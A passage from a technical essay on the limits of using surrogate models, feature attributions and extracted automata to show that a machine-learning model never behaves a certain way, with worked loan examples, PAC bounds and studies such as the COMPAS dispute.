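For the same million trees, with ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, allowing five errors raises the number of queries required from 1,700 to about 4,200. The standard bound is the right one for k = 0, because this formula then has an extra factor of ε inside the logarithm that the proof does not justify. The formula also gives too few queries for k = 1.

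The required sample grows slowly with the number of candidate trees because it depends on that number's logarithm. By Ozaki and colleagues' count, increasing the tests per tree from 3 to 18 multiplies the number of candidates by about 10^17. With five errors allowed, the required sample rises only from 204 to 401.

Those samples are so small because the tolerance is loose. The experiments used ε = 20 percent and δ = 10 percent. If all 360 sentences in the study are equally likely, a tree could be wrong about 72 of them and still meet the guarantee. Only 45 sentences are about nurses, so it could give the wrong pronoun for every one. The actual trees were much better, but the evidence for this comes from counting all the disagreements, not from the guarantee.

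A PAC guarantee also holds only for the distribution that supplied the queries. TREPAN draws extra queries for branches with few examples, using a different distribution for each branch. Ozaki and colleagues would like to combine that kind of sampling with a guarantee, but point out that the PAC framework would need adapting first.

### Average fidelity and small groups

A high average can hide poor fidelity for a small group. If a group makes up 2 percent of inputs, a surrogate with 99 percent fidelity could be wrong about half of its members. A claim that the model never does something to people in that group needs the group's own fidelity, since the bound becomes

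Pr[f shows B | group] ≤ Pr[g shows B | group] + 1 − fidelity within the group.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how far fidelity varies between groups. They used four datasets, covering income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model based on a weighted sum of the features. They then fitted surrogates on separate data and tested them on records that neither model had seen. Two of the surrogates were global: a small decision tree and an additive model like the one Tan and colleagues used. They did not use the protected attribute as a feature when training these models.

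Their main measure is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group with the lowest score. In percentage points, averaged over five repetitions, the results were:

| Task | Groups | Neural network, additive surrogate | Neural network, tree | Logistic regression, additive surrogate | Logistic regression, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
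| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 13.5 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Most of the gaps are small, but the bar exam network has larger ones. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 13.5 points below the average, so the bound for that group is at least 13.5 percent, however high the average was. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so an auditor can't rely on size to choose which group to check.

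Balagopalan and colleagues repeated minority records until every group had equal weight in the surrogate tree's training data. This did not reliably reduce the fidelity gaps between groups, and for the logistic regression on intensive care data it made the gap substantially larger. A small tree can make only a limited number of tests, whatever the mix of its training data.

After the bar exam network was retrained to make its approval rates more equal across racial groups, the average difference in the tree's fidelity between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But on a second measure, which compares how the tree and the network rank people, the difference rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

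Group fidelity also affects claims about outcome disparity. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the disparity in the surrogate's decisions minus the disparity in the model's decisions equals the difference between the groups' average signed errors. A signed error is +1 when the surrogate approves someone the model refuses and −1 in the opposite case. On the full loan grid, the rule on income wrongly approves 5 of the 1,000 inputs in group B and makes no errors in group A. The rule shows no disparity, but the model approves group B half a percentage point less often than group A. With the mirrored exceptions from the first section, the rule makes five such errors in each group. These errors cancel out, so the rule correctly shows no disparity, but it is still wrong about invariance.

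### Checking a property while learning an automaton

For models that read sequences, an analyst can extract an automaton and check a property on it with software that searches all its paths. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) compares this with checking the property during extraction.

If the automaton has a PAC guarantee and never violates the property, then by the argument at the start of this section, the network violates it on at most a share ε of sequences. The paper proves that this bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. If the automaton does violate the property on some sequence, the network may not, because the automaton may be wrong about what the network does on that sequence.

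Their alternative changes what L\* learns. The automaton no longer imitates the network. It describes the set of violations, meaning the sequences that the network accepts and the property forbids. To answer a membership query, the method runs the network on the sequence and checks the sequence against the property. There are two possible outcomes:

- The learned automaton accepts nothing and passes a random test. Violations then have probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.
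- The automaton accepts something. The network then certainly violates the property, because L\* creates an accepting state only after a query has found an actual violation.

The first outcome guarantees only as much as checking an extracted automaton does. A random test with no failures provides the same kind of evidence without a surrogate. The method's advantages are practical. It never raises a false alarm, doesn't have to build an automaton for the whole network, and works for properties that automata can't express.

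The older approach produced false alarms. One network recognized valid action sequences of a car's cruise controller with 99.91 percent accuracy, and the property being checked restricted when braking could occur. At the two looser settings, five of the ten extraction attempts produced an automaton that violated the property. But the network rejected every offending sequence, and testing 2 million more random sequences for each of these automata found no violation by the network. The new method reported no violations in any run, and each run took less than a second.

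The extracted automata also had weaker guarantees than the chosen settings suggest, because extraction had stopped at a size limit with disagreements remaining. With ε set to 1 percent, the average guarantee was 7.3 percent, and with ε at 0.1 percent it was 22.7 percent.

On a test set of 33,600 system logs, a classifier never labeled an anomalous log as normal. Some message types never occurred in the normal logs used for training, so Mayr and colleagues checked whether the classifier always flagged logs containing them. Their method, which uses L\*, found logs with those message types that the classifier accepted as normal, taking under six seconds on average to find the first one. L\* composes its own sequences from the available symbols, so it can reach combinations that are missing from a test set.

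Every attempt to extract an automaton from a network that detects a particular pattern in DNA ran out of time, but random testing could still check the property directly. At the strictest setting, the test used 105,967 sequences, took about 14 minutes, and showed with 99.99 percent confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 sequences violates the property.

A network trained to recognize correctly nested brackets is the clearest example of why such a result doesn't mean "never." It was 99.646 percent accurate but accepted some badly nested strings. Mayr and colleagues ran their check five times at each of three settings. At least three runs finished within the time limit at each setting, but only one found a violation. The other completed runs may well have given correct limits on how often violations occur, but it would have been wrong to conclude from them that the network never accepts a badly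 nested string.

### Stability of a surrogate and of the model

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, use a register automaton as a surrogate for sequences of numbers, such as daily prices. A register automaton is a finite automaton with a few registers that store earlier values, so it can compare today's price with the last peak. They check local stability, which means that no sequence within a set distance of the input gets a different label.

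1. Learn a candidate automaton from sequences that the network has labeled.
2. Draw 600 fresh sequences and reject the candidate if it disagrees with the network on more than 30 of them.
3. For each sequence where the two agree, compute whether any nearby sequence would change the automaton's label. This search is exact and has no limit on the length of the nearby sequence.
4. If there is such a sequence, run the network on it. If the network's label changes too, this is a real counterexample. If it doesn't, add the sequence to the training examples and learn again.

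An accepted automaton agrees with the network on at least 90 percent of sequences from the reference distribution, with 95 percent confidence. The number of candidate automata doesn't affect this guarantee, because the candidate was chosen without using the 600 test sequences. The required sample size is ln(1/δ)/(2γ²), where γ is the slack between the observed and the guaranteed agreement, here 5 percentage points. This method works well for a coarse guarantee but not for rare behavior, because reducing γ to 0.01 percentage points would take about 150 million sequences.

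Repeating the procedure until a candidate passes also weakens the guarantee. The experiments allowed up to ten rounds, and each round adds another 5 percent chance of accepting an automaton below the 90 percent mark. After ten rounds, the guaranteed confidence is only 50 percent. Hong and colleagues note that a larger sample in each round restores the original confidence. At these settings, each round needs about 460 more sequences.

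In 190 runs, the method found a real instability in the network 142 times, accepted an automaton 38 times and reached no verdict 10 times. It also discarded 1,837 sequences that changed the automaton's label but not the network's. So the automaton and the network often differed near inputs on which they agreed, even though the accepted automata matched the network on at least 95.2 percent of the validation samples.

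Those differences matter for a claim of absence. Step 3 can prove that no nearby sequence changes the automaton's label, but Hong and colleagues state that the network's label may still change. The nearby sequences are not drawn from the reference distribution, so the 90 percent agreement does not apply to them. Likewise, in the loan example, fidelity on real applicants did not apply to the same applicants with their group switched.

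### When a limit on frequency is enough

Many decisions don't need a universal claim. If each occurrence of a behavior does limited harm, a limit on its frequency also limits the expected harm. A lender with a million applications a year and the 0.01 percent bound knows that an applicant's group changes the decision in at most about 100 cases a year. That may be enough to decide whether to pay for a manual review of refusals or to replace the model. Engineers accept failure rates for physical components for similar reasons.

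A surrogate also has an advantage over testing one behavior at a time. Once an analyst has established that the surrogate and the model disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, ε also limits how often the model shows any behavior that is visible in a single output and that the surrogate lacks. This holds even for behaviors nobody had thought of when drawing the sample. Separate tests of the model can give a tighter limit for each behavior, but each new test brings another chance of false reassurance. A single guarantee that covers all the answers is therefore very useful to someone who wants to read through a model's rules and ask many questions about it.

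The argument is weaker when inputs come from a different distribution than the one the analyst sampled, or when someone is deliberately looking for exceptions. It fails when a single occurrence is unacceptable. Regulation B sets no rate at which creditors may consider race, and an applicant refused for being in group B isn't helped by the other 999,900 decisions.

A practical version of "never" could cover only the next million applications. To keep the chance of even one disagreement among them below 5 percent, ε would have to be 0.000005 percent. With a million candidate trees, the standard bound then requires about 336 million queries, or 336 for each application. If the model takes group as an input, the lender could instead run it twice on each application as it arrives, once with each group. This would catch every violation among its actual applicants with only one extra query per application.

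## Equally faithful explanations that disagree about an attribute

A surrogate's fidelity limits how often it can differ from the model, but it doesn't show which features the model uses. Even on familiar data, a surrogate that includes a protected attribute can match the model as well as one that omits it. This can happen whenever two features usually vary together, because a surrogate can use either one in place of the other.

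Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half in group A and half in group B, who live in two postcodes, North and South. In group A, 475 people live in North and 25 in South, and group B is the reverse, so postcode matches group for 95 percent of applicants. The table compares three possible models with two surrogates that each use a single test.

| Model | Fidelity of "approve North" | Fidelity of "approve group A" | Applicants whose decision changes with group |
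|---|---|---|---|
| Approve group A | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Approve North | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Approve only group A in North | 97.5% | 97.5% | 50% |

The first model decides by group alone, yet a surrogate that splits on postcode and does not use group has 95 percent fidelity. The test from the previous section would expose this omission, because switching every applicant's group raises the surrogate's disagreement with the model from 5 percent of applicants to 95 percent.

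The second model uses only postcode, but a surrogate that splits on group also has 95 percent fidelity. An auditor who relied on that surrogate would accuse the lender of using group directly, when the real issue is that postcode is a proxy for group. Deleting the group column from the lender's data would not change any of the decisions.

An analyst with both columns can tell these two cases apart, because the correct surrogate matches the model on every applicant. The wrong surrogate is a danger mainly when the analyst lacks the column the model uses. With the third model, having both columns doesn't help an analyst limited to one test. "Approve North" is wrong about the 25 people in group B who live in North, and "approve group A" is wrong about the 25 people in group A who live in South. The two surrogates have the same fidelity and size, so which one the software returns may depend on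 something as arbitrary as the order of the columns.

### How a penalty on size drops a feature

Suppose the software trades fidelity against simplicity by minimizing

(1 − fidelity) + λ × (number of tests),

where λ is the price of each test. For the third model, a tree with both tests is exact and costs 2λ, while either single test costs 0.025 + λ. If λ is above 0.025, the software drops one of the two features, although each of them affects the decision for half of the applicants.

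A much smaller penalty is enough to remove a feature that matters in few cases. Capturing the loan model's exception for group B takes three tests beyond the one on income, and together those three add only 0.25 percentage points of fidelity. The software therefore omits the group attribute whenever λ is above a third of that, about 0.08 percentage points per test.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over this kind of inference concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, as a surrogate for the COMPAS model, which it couldn't inspect. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the regression, which used race, sex, age, number of prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended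 within two years to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant above low risk.

The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for the other factors. The coefficients give the same figure for a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend. His chance of a higher score is 17.9 percent if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is Black. ProPublica's news story presented the regression as isolating the effect of race. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

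Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that the race coefficient could result from how ProPublica handled age. The regression sorted people into three age bins (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). To estimate how COMPAS uses age, they plotted the raw scores behind the published 1-to-10 ratings and traced the lowest scores at each age. These should belong to people with no criminal history or other risk factors, so only age should affect their scores. The curve falls steeply for young people and then flattens.

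By this estimate, age alone makes a 26-year-old's raw score about 0.78 higher than a 44-year-old's, but ProPublica's regression puts both in the same age bin. The 2018 preprint by Rudin and colleagues wrongly described ProPublica's age term as linear, but it also notes that Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white defendants. If this is also true within the bins, the race coefficient includes part of the effect of age.

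Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the estimated age curve from the scores and fitted four types of model to what remained, with and without race as a feature. All the models also received age and criminal history. The typical errors (root mean square) were:

| Type of model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
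| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

For every model that used race, there was another nearly as accurate that did not. Rudin and colleagues concluded that an accurate model containing race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race, and they hypothesized that any dependence on race beyond what age and criminal history explain is weak at most.

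This is a good objection to ProPublica's inference, but it does not establish the opposite claim. Including race lowered the error in all eight comparisons, by about 2 to 3 percent, and an average error can hide a larger effect on a few people. The data also lacked all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, and none of the models explained the remaining scores well. Rudin and colleagues similarly argue that other surrogates of COMPAS, including the additive student of Tan and colleagues, can attribute the influence of inputs they lack to whatever correlates with those inputs.

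Two Northpointe representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken an informal formula in a practitioners' guide for a technical description, and that the guide was not meant to cover transformations of variables such as age. They also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reanalysis had counted charges, and that the models without age had still included age at first arrest. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues took the remark about transformations as a sign that age does enter COMPAS nonlinearly. When they recounted using arrests, the link between COMPAS and criminal history became somewhat clearer. They found no dependence on age at first arrest.

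None of these points shows how COMPAS treats race. The case is a plausible example of a surrogate that includes race when the model uses something correlated with it, but nobody can confirm this without the formula. ProPublica's other main finding is an outcome disparity, which anyone can calculate from the scores and reoffending records without a surrogate. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

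### Why near-zero importance does not establish invariance

Instead of fitting a surrogate, an analyst may compute how important each feature is to the model and treat a value near zero as proof that the model ignores the feature. One common method is to reassign a feature's values at random and measure how much the outputs change. In the loan model, reassigning group at random changes an average of 5 decisions in 2,000, or 0.25 percent. A report that rounds to whole percentages would list the importance of group as zero.

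Feature attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even when the feature has a large effect. For a single input, they assign each feature a number that is supposed to represent its contribution to the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties that these have:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline, which is often the training data.
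- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Completeness can hide a feature's local effect even in a model with one feature. Suppose the output is z², and z is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the baseline, so the average output is 1/3. At z = 0.577 the output is also 1/3, so completeness requires the attribution of z to be zero, even though a small increase in z raises the output at a rate of 1.15 per unit. An analyst who wants to know what happens if z changes at this input can't tell from the attribution, because it compares the input with distant ones.

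Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any attribution value and any way in which the output might respond to a feature near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. The proof sets the nearby behavior as required and then adjusts the model farther away until the attribution reaches the chosen value. A model that ignores the feature nearby and one that depends on it can therefore have identical attributions. For any test based only on the attribution, it follows that

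specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the worst-case chance of clearing a model that has none. Random guessing does equally well. If an analyst ignored the attribution and flagged 30 percent of models at random, sensitivity would be 30 percent and specificity 70 percent.

The theorem needs a feature with more than a few possible values and a model class that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size can. It does not directly cover an attribute with two values, but SHAP can fail there too. Imagine a credit score for applicants who are evenly split between groups A and B, with one third of each group owning homes. Among homeowners, group A gets 1 point more than group B. Among renters, group A gets 2 points less. For a homeowner in group A, SHAP averages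 two effects:

1. Learning the person's group first lowers the expected score by 0.5, because most people are renters.
2. Learning the group after learning that the person owns a home raises it by 0.5.

The average is zero, and the same cancellation occurs for homeowners in group B. SHAP therefore assigns exactly zero attribution to group for every homeowner, although switching group changes each homeowner's score by one point.

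Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time and checked whether the size of its attribution predicted how much the output varied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the mistake of taking near-zero values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

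Correlated features are a further difficulty. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for much simpler functions with only one set of correlated features, and shows that attributing the output to whole sets of features can avoid it. The lender would then get a single value for group and postcode together, which would not show whether the model uses group.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 percent probability, whether changing ten features by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. This result requires a limit on how fast the output can change.

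### Agreement between language models

Researchers face a similar problem when they study an open language model in order to learn about a closed one, whose internals they can't inspect. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested whether models that agree on answers also rely on the same parts of the input. These surrogates are existing models that nobody fitted to imitate the target. The study defines four levels of agreement:

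1. Prediction fidelity compares how strongly the two models favor each answer.
2. Attribution fidelity compares how much those preferences change when the researchers delete one part of the prompt.
3. Mechanistic fidelity compares internal measurements, such as attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of the text.
4. Cross-level fidelity measures how well the surrogate's internal measurements predict the target's attributions.

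The first two need only the probabilities of a few likely answers, which some companies make available for closed models. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on four benchmarks. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because these probabilities aren't available for them.

The main benchmark, BoolQ, has yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from 3,270 prompts, for a total of 27,516 deletions per model. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 when one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The median r² across pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168. Across seven settings, predictions agreed more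 than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

However, much of the agreement on predictions comes from both models giving the same answer. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the BoolQ prompts by correct answer, the gap mostly closed:

| Prompts | Median agreement on predictions | Median agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
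| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The study shows that high agreement between two models' answers is poor evidence that the models use the same information, partly because they can reach the same correct answer from different sentences. It doesn't show that attributions always agree less than predictions.

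Similar internals were no better as evidence. Among the open models, median agreement on average attention was 0.904, but one model's attention predicted another's attributions with a median r² of only 0.002.

Some individual explanations did transfer. On the third of prompts where a single passage sentence most strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified the sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent by chance. On the other two thirds, the rate was 47 percent. This may help find the main reason for an answer, but a claim of absence requires assurance that a sentence with no influence on the open model also has none on the closed one. Deleting the sentence from the closed model's prompt would test this more directly, without a surrogate.

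### Comparing the whole set of faithful surrogates

One answer to the choice between surrogates is not to choose. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, examine every model in a chosen class whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's. They measure how much each one relies on a feature by

reliance = (error after scrambling the feature) / (ordinary error).

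A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference on average. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the set.

For the lender that approves only group A in North, both single-test surrogates have an error of 2.5 percent. Scrambling group leaves the error of "approve North" unchanged, so its reliance on group is 1. The error of "approve group A" rises to 50 percent, so its reliance is 20. Reporting the range of 1 to 20 shows that the data and the size limit don't determine whether the model uses group. If the analyst allows two tests and requires fidelity above 97.5 percent, every remaining tree uses both features.

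Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS and found that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. They only had to assume that their class contained an accurate model with the same reliance on race and sex as COMPAS, not that it contained COMPAS itself. But their finding is much weaker than a claim that the score never uses these factors. Computing the range is also an open problem for complicated classes such as neural networks.

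Faithful surrogates can look fairer than the model they describe. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) propose measuring this risk by the range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. The same approach works for other properties of a surrogate.

A wide range is a good reason to reject a claim that rests on one surrogate, but a narrow range is less informative because all the surrogates may miss the same behavior. For the loan model, every tree with at most three tests and a fidelity of at least 99.75 percent gives both groups the same decision, even though group does affect the model's decisions.

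## Inputs unlike the data the explanation was fitted to

Analysts usually measure a surrogate's fidelity on inputs that resemble past data, but a claim that a model never exhibits a behavior also covers inputs that are rare in those data or missing from them. This gap matters even if the model and the surrogate stay the same, because the inputs can change.

For example, the loan model refuses group B applicants with debt 9 and tenure 0 even if their income is at least 5. In the earlier lender example, applicants with the affected combinations were 0.01 percent of the total, half from each group, and the rule on income had a fidelity of 99.995 percent. If a recession raises their share to 3 percent, the rule's fidelity falls to 98.5 percent, and the number of decisions that depend on the applicant's group rises from 100 to 30,000 per million.

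How far fidelity can fall depends on how much more common the affected inputs become. If no input becomes more than r times as common, then

disagreement after the change ≤ r × disagreement before it.

Here r is 300, so the limit is 300 × 0.005 percent = 1.5 percent, which is also the actual disagreement. A PAC guarantee weakens by the same factor, so a guarantee of at most 0.01 percent disagreement before the recession becomes one of at most 3 percent during it. Analysts rarely know r in advance, and no finite r exists if the new inputs include one that could not occur before.

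If the affected applicants all belong to group A instead, fidelity stays at 100 percent no matter how common they are, even though switching their group would change every one of their decisions. More records from the same population wouldn't reveal this, because it contains no such applicants from group B. The lender won't find out until one applies, unless someone constructs the switched applications and runs the model on them first.

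### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar sequences

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues measured this gap for small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). Their surrogates are copies of the original network, rather than trees or rules, with some internal numbers replaced by simpler ones that researchers can plot and interpret.

In the main experiment, the networks learned to close brackets. The training data contained 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The networks were tested on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. Some test sequences had the same pattern of opening and closing as a training sequence but different bracket types. Others had new patterns or deeper nesting. Accuracy was perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about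 75 percent on deeper nesting.

The networks had two layers, and the second used attention to find the bracket that needed closing. Friedman and colleagues simplified that layer in three ways:

- **Singular vectors:** They collected the numbers that determine attention for 1,000 training sequences, found the directions in which these numbers vary most, and discarded the other directions.
- **Clustering:** They sorted the same numbers into clusters and replaced each set of numbers with the center of the nearest cluster.
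- **One-hot attention:** They put all the attention on the position with the highest score, which requires no data.

With four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified networks made the same prediction as the originals on nearly all familiar patterns. Agreement was considerably lower on new patterns, even though the originals still made almost no mistakes there. Clustering also matched the originals better on familiar patterns than on new patterns or deeper nesting. One-hot attention closely matched the originals on familiar and new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than they were.

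That last result is the most worrying for claims that a model never exhibits a behavior. If the simplified network is more accurate, the original makes some mistakes that the simplified one doesn't. Someone who studied only the simplified network could wrongly conclude that the original never makes them.

The simplified networks kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost some of the detail that distinguishes one depth from another. An eight-dimensional version made errors similar to the original's at shallower depths, but the two diverged beyond depth ten, with the original often succeeding at depths 11 and 12 where the simplified version failed.

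A second experiment used larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. Each attention head in these networks computes its own attention pattern, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time. The simplified network consistently agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. One head, which seems to help copy earlier words, was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions. Agreement on repeated words was then 75 percent in Java and as little as 61 percent in the other languages, counting only characters that the original network predicted correctly.

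Unfamiliar inputs did not always cause a gap. Java functions with deeper nesting caused none, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket. Neither did a test in which networks had to use a familiar verb in new combinations. Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification to more varied data could help in some cases, but a feature that matters mainly for unfamiliar inputs may still be too weak for the simplification to keep. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. The next section describes circuits, or subsets of a network's components, that were nearly exact on one set of prompts but failed on fresh ones.

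### Using extracted automata to find failing strings

A surrogate can also help find the exceptions. The method of Weiss and colleagues, described earlier, extracts an automaton from a recurrent network and keeps searching for strings on which the two disagree. They used it on networks with perfect scores on training and test data, and found simple strings that these networks misclassified.

One network learned a language of letters and the digits 1 to 5. A valid string contains all five digits in ascending order, with repeats allowed and letters scattered among them. The network classified all 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, the method proposed the correct automaton for this language, so the automaton agreed with the network on all 22,000 strings. An analyst who stopped there would have concluded that the network never accepts a string without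 a 5. But the method kept searching and, about 85 seconds later, found that the network accepts "aca11".

Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, also scored perfectly on its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. But it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Finding this string took 1.6 seconds, while random sampling with a limit of 400 seconds found no counterexample other than the one supplied at the start. A third network, trained on about 44,700 strings to recognize balanced parentheses, accepted an unbalanced string that random sampling also missed.

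The method checks each suspicious string on the network itself, so every counterexample it reports is real, even if the automaton matches the network poorly on other strings. A search that finds no counterexample is much weaker evidence. After 400 seconds, the automaton for the digit language had 118 states and matched the network on every training string and on over 99.9 percent of sampled strings at each length, but the method had not established that the two were equivalent. Even a much larger test set can miss errors. Weiss and colleagues cite a network for converting numbers that made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but a few on a further 240,000.

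### Underspecification

Two models that agree on familiar data can differ on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only this difference. With β = 0.5 and D = 5, the rate is 0.3 a day. It is also 0.3 with β = 0.35 and D = 20. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

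1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD),

which is about 23 percent for the first pair and 58 percent for the second. Both fit the early data equally well.

To test for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines choices such as the starting weights. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, did the same with a speech recognition model, changing the seed for its final stage of training. In each case, the models looked nearly interchangeable on familiar data:

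| Models and measure | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers, standard deviation of accuracy | 0.1 points | 2.4 points (pixelated images) |
| The same classifiers, images on which two of them disagree | 25% | 51% (same classes of object, unusual settings) |
| 30 larger classifiers with more training data, images on which two of them disagree | 9% | 25% (same classes of object, unusual settings) |
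| 6 speech models, range of word error rates | 0.04 points | 8.57 points (a different speech collection) |

The seed also affected how the models treated social groups. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to score how similar two sentences are. For each profession, they compared how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" scored to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The correlation between the difference in these scores and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, although all were about equally accurate. In the speech study, changing only the seed changed the error rate for Black speakers by 4.68 points. More varied training data reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups but did not remove it.

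A surrogate and its model also agree on familiar data, but they are usually less similar than two networks from the same training procedure. There is little reason to expect a short decision tree to match a neural network on unfamiliar inputs.

Underspecification is also a reason not to transfer a claim from the model an explanation was fitted to onto a retrained one. Even provable properties can vary widely between training seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a computation could prove that small changes to an input leave a network's label unchanged. Across ten seeds, the results differed by up to 83 percentage points.

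### Sampling and auditing beyond the data

An analyst with query access can always find out what the model would decide about an imaginary loan applicant, so sampling beyond the data can close part of the gap. Someone training a model on real outcomes can't do the same, because nobody knows whether an imaginary applicant would repay.

In the lender example before the recession, the rule on income was wrong for about 1 applicant in 20,000. Finding one of these errors with 95 percent probability takes about 60,000 real applications. Five of the 2,000 possible inputs reveal the error, so an analyst who samples uniformly from those inputs needs only about 1,200 draws for the same probability. Uniform sampling also works when all the affected applicants belong to group A, a case in which real applications would never reveal the error. For attribute invariance, switching the group in each real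 record, as described earlier, takes less work.

Uniform sampling becomes less useful as the number of features grows. Twenty features with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, so no practical sample covers more than a tiny fraction of them, and most of the combinations may make no sense. Anyone sampling beyond the data therefore has to choose which unfamiliar inputs to try.

That choice can also leave some behavior undetected. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, Da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars that can describe nested structures such as brackets. They found that an earlier method queried the network only on well-formed sequences, so it could not detect what the network did with malformed ones. Their version also tests malformed sequences and estimates how far the network deviates from any grammar of this kind. It works on transformers and needs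 only their yes-or-no answers.

Good results on one kind of unfamiliar input don't guarantee good results on another. For example, one-hot attention matched the bracket networks on new patterns but not on deeper nesting. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also warns that a model may do well on unfamiliar data by accident.

Another approach is to make the audit imitate the way people will use the surrogate. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study surrogates that predict the results of expensive experiments. A researcher has the surrogate score N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. This favors candidates that the surrogate overrates. If it badly overrates a share p of candidates, the chance of picking one of them can be as high as

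1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1 percent and N = 1,000, that is 63 percent. The same surrogate would look very reliable on a random sample of candidates.

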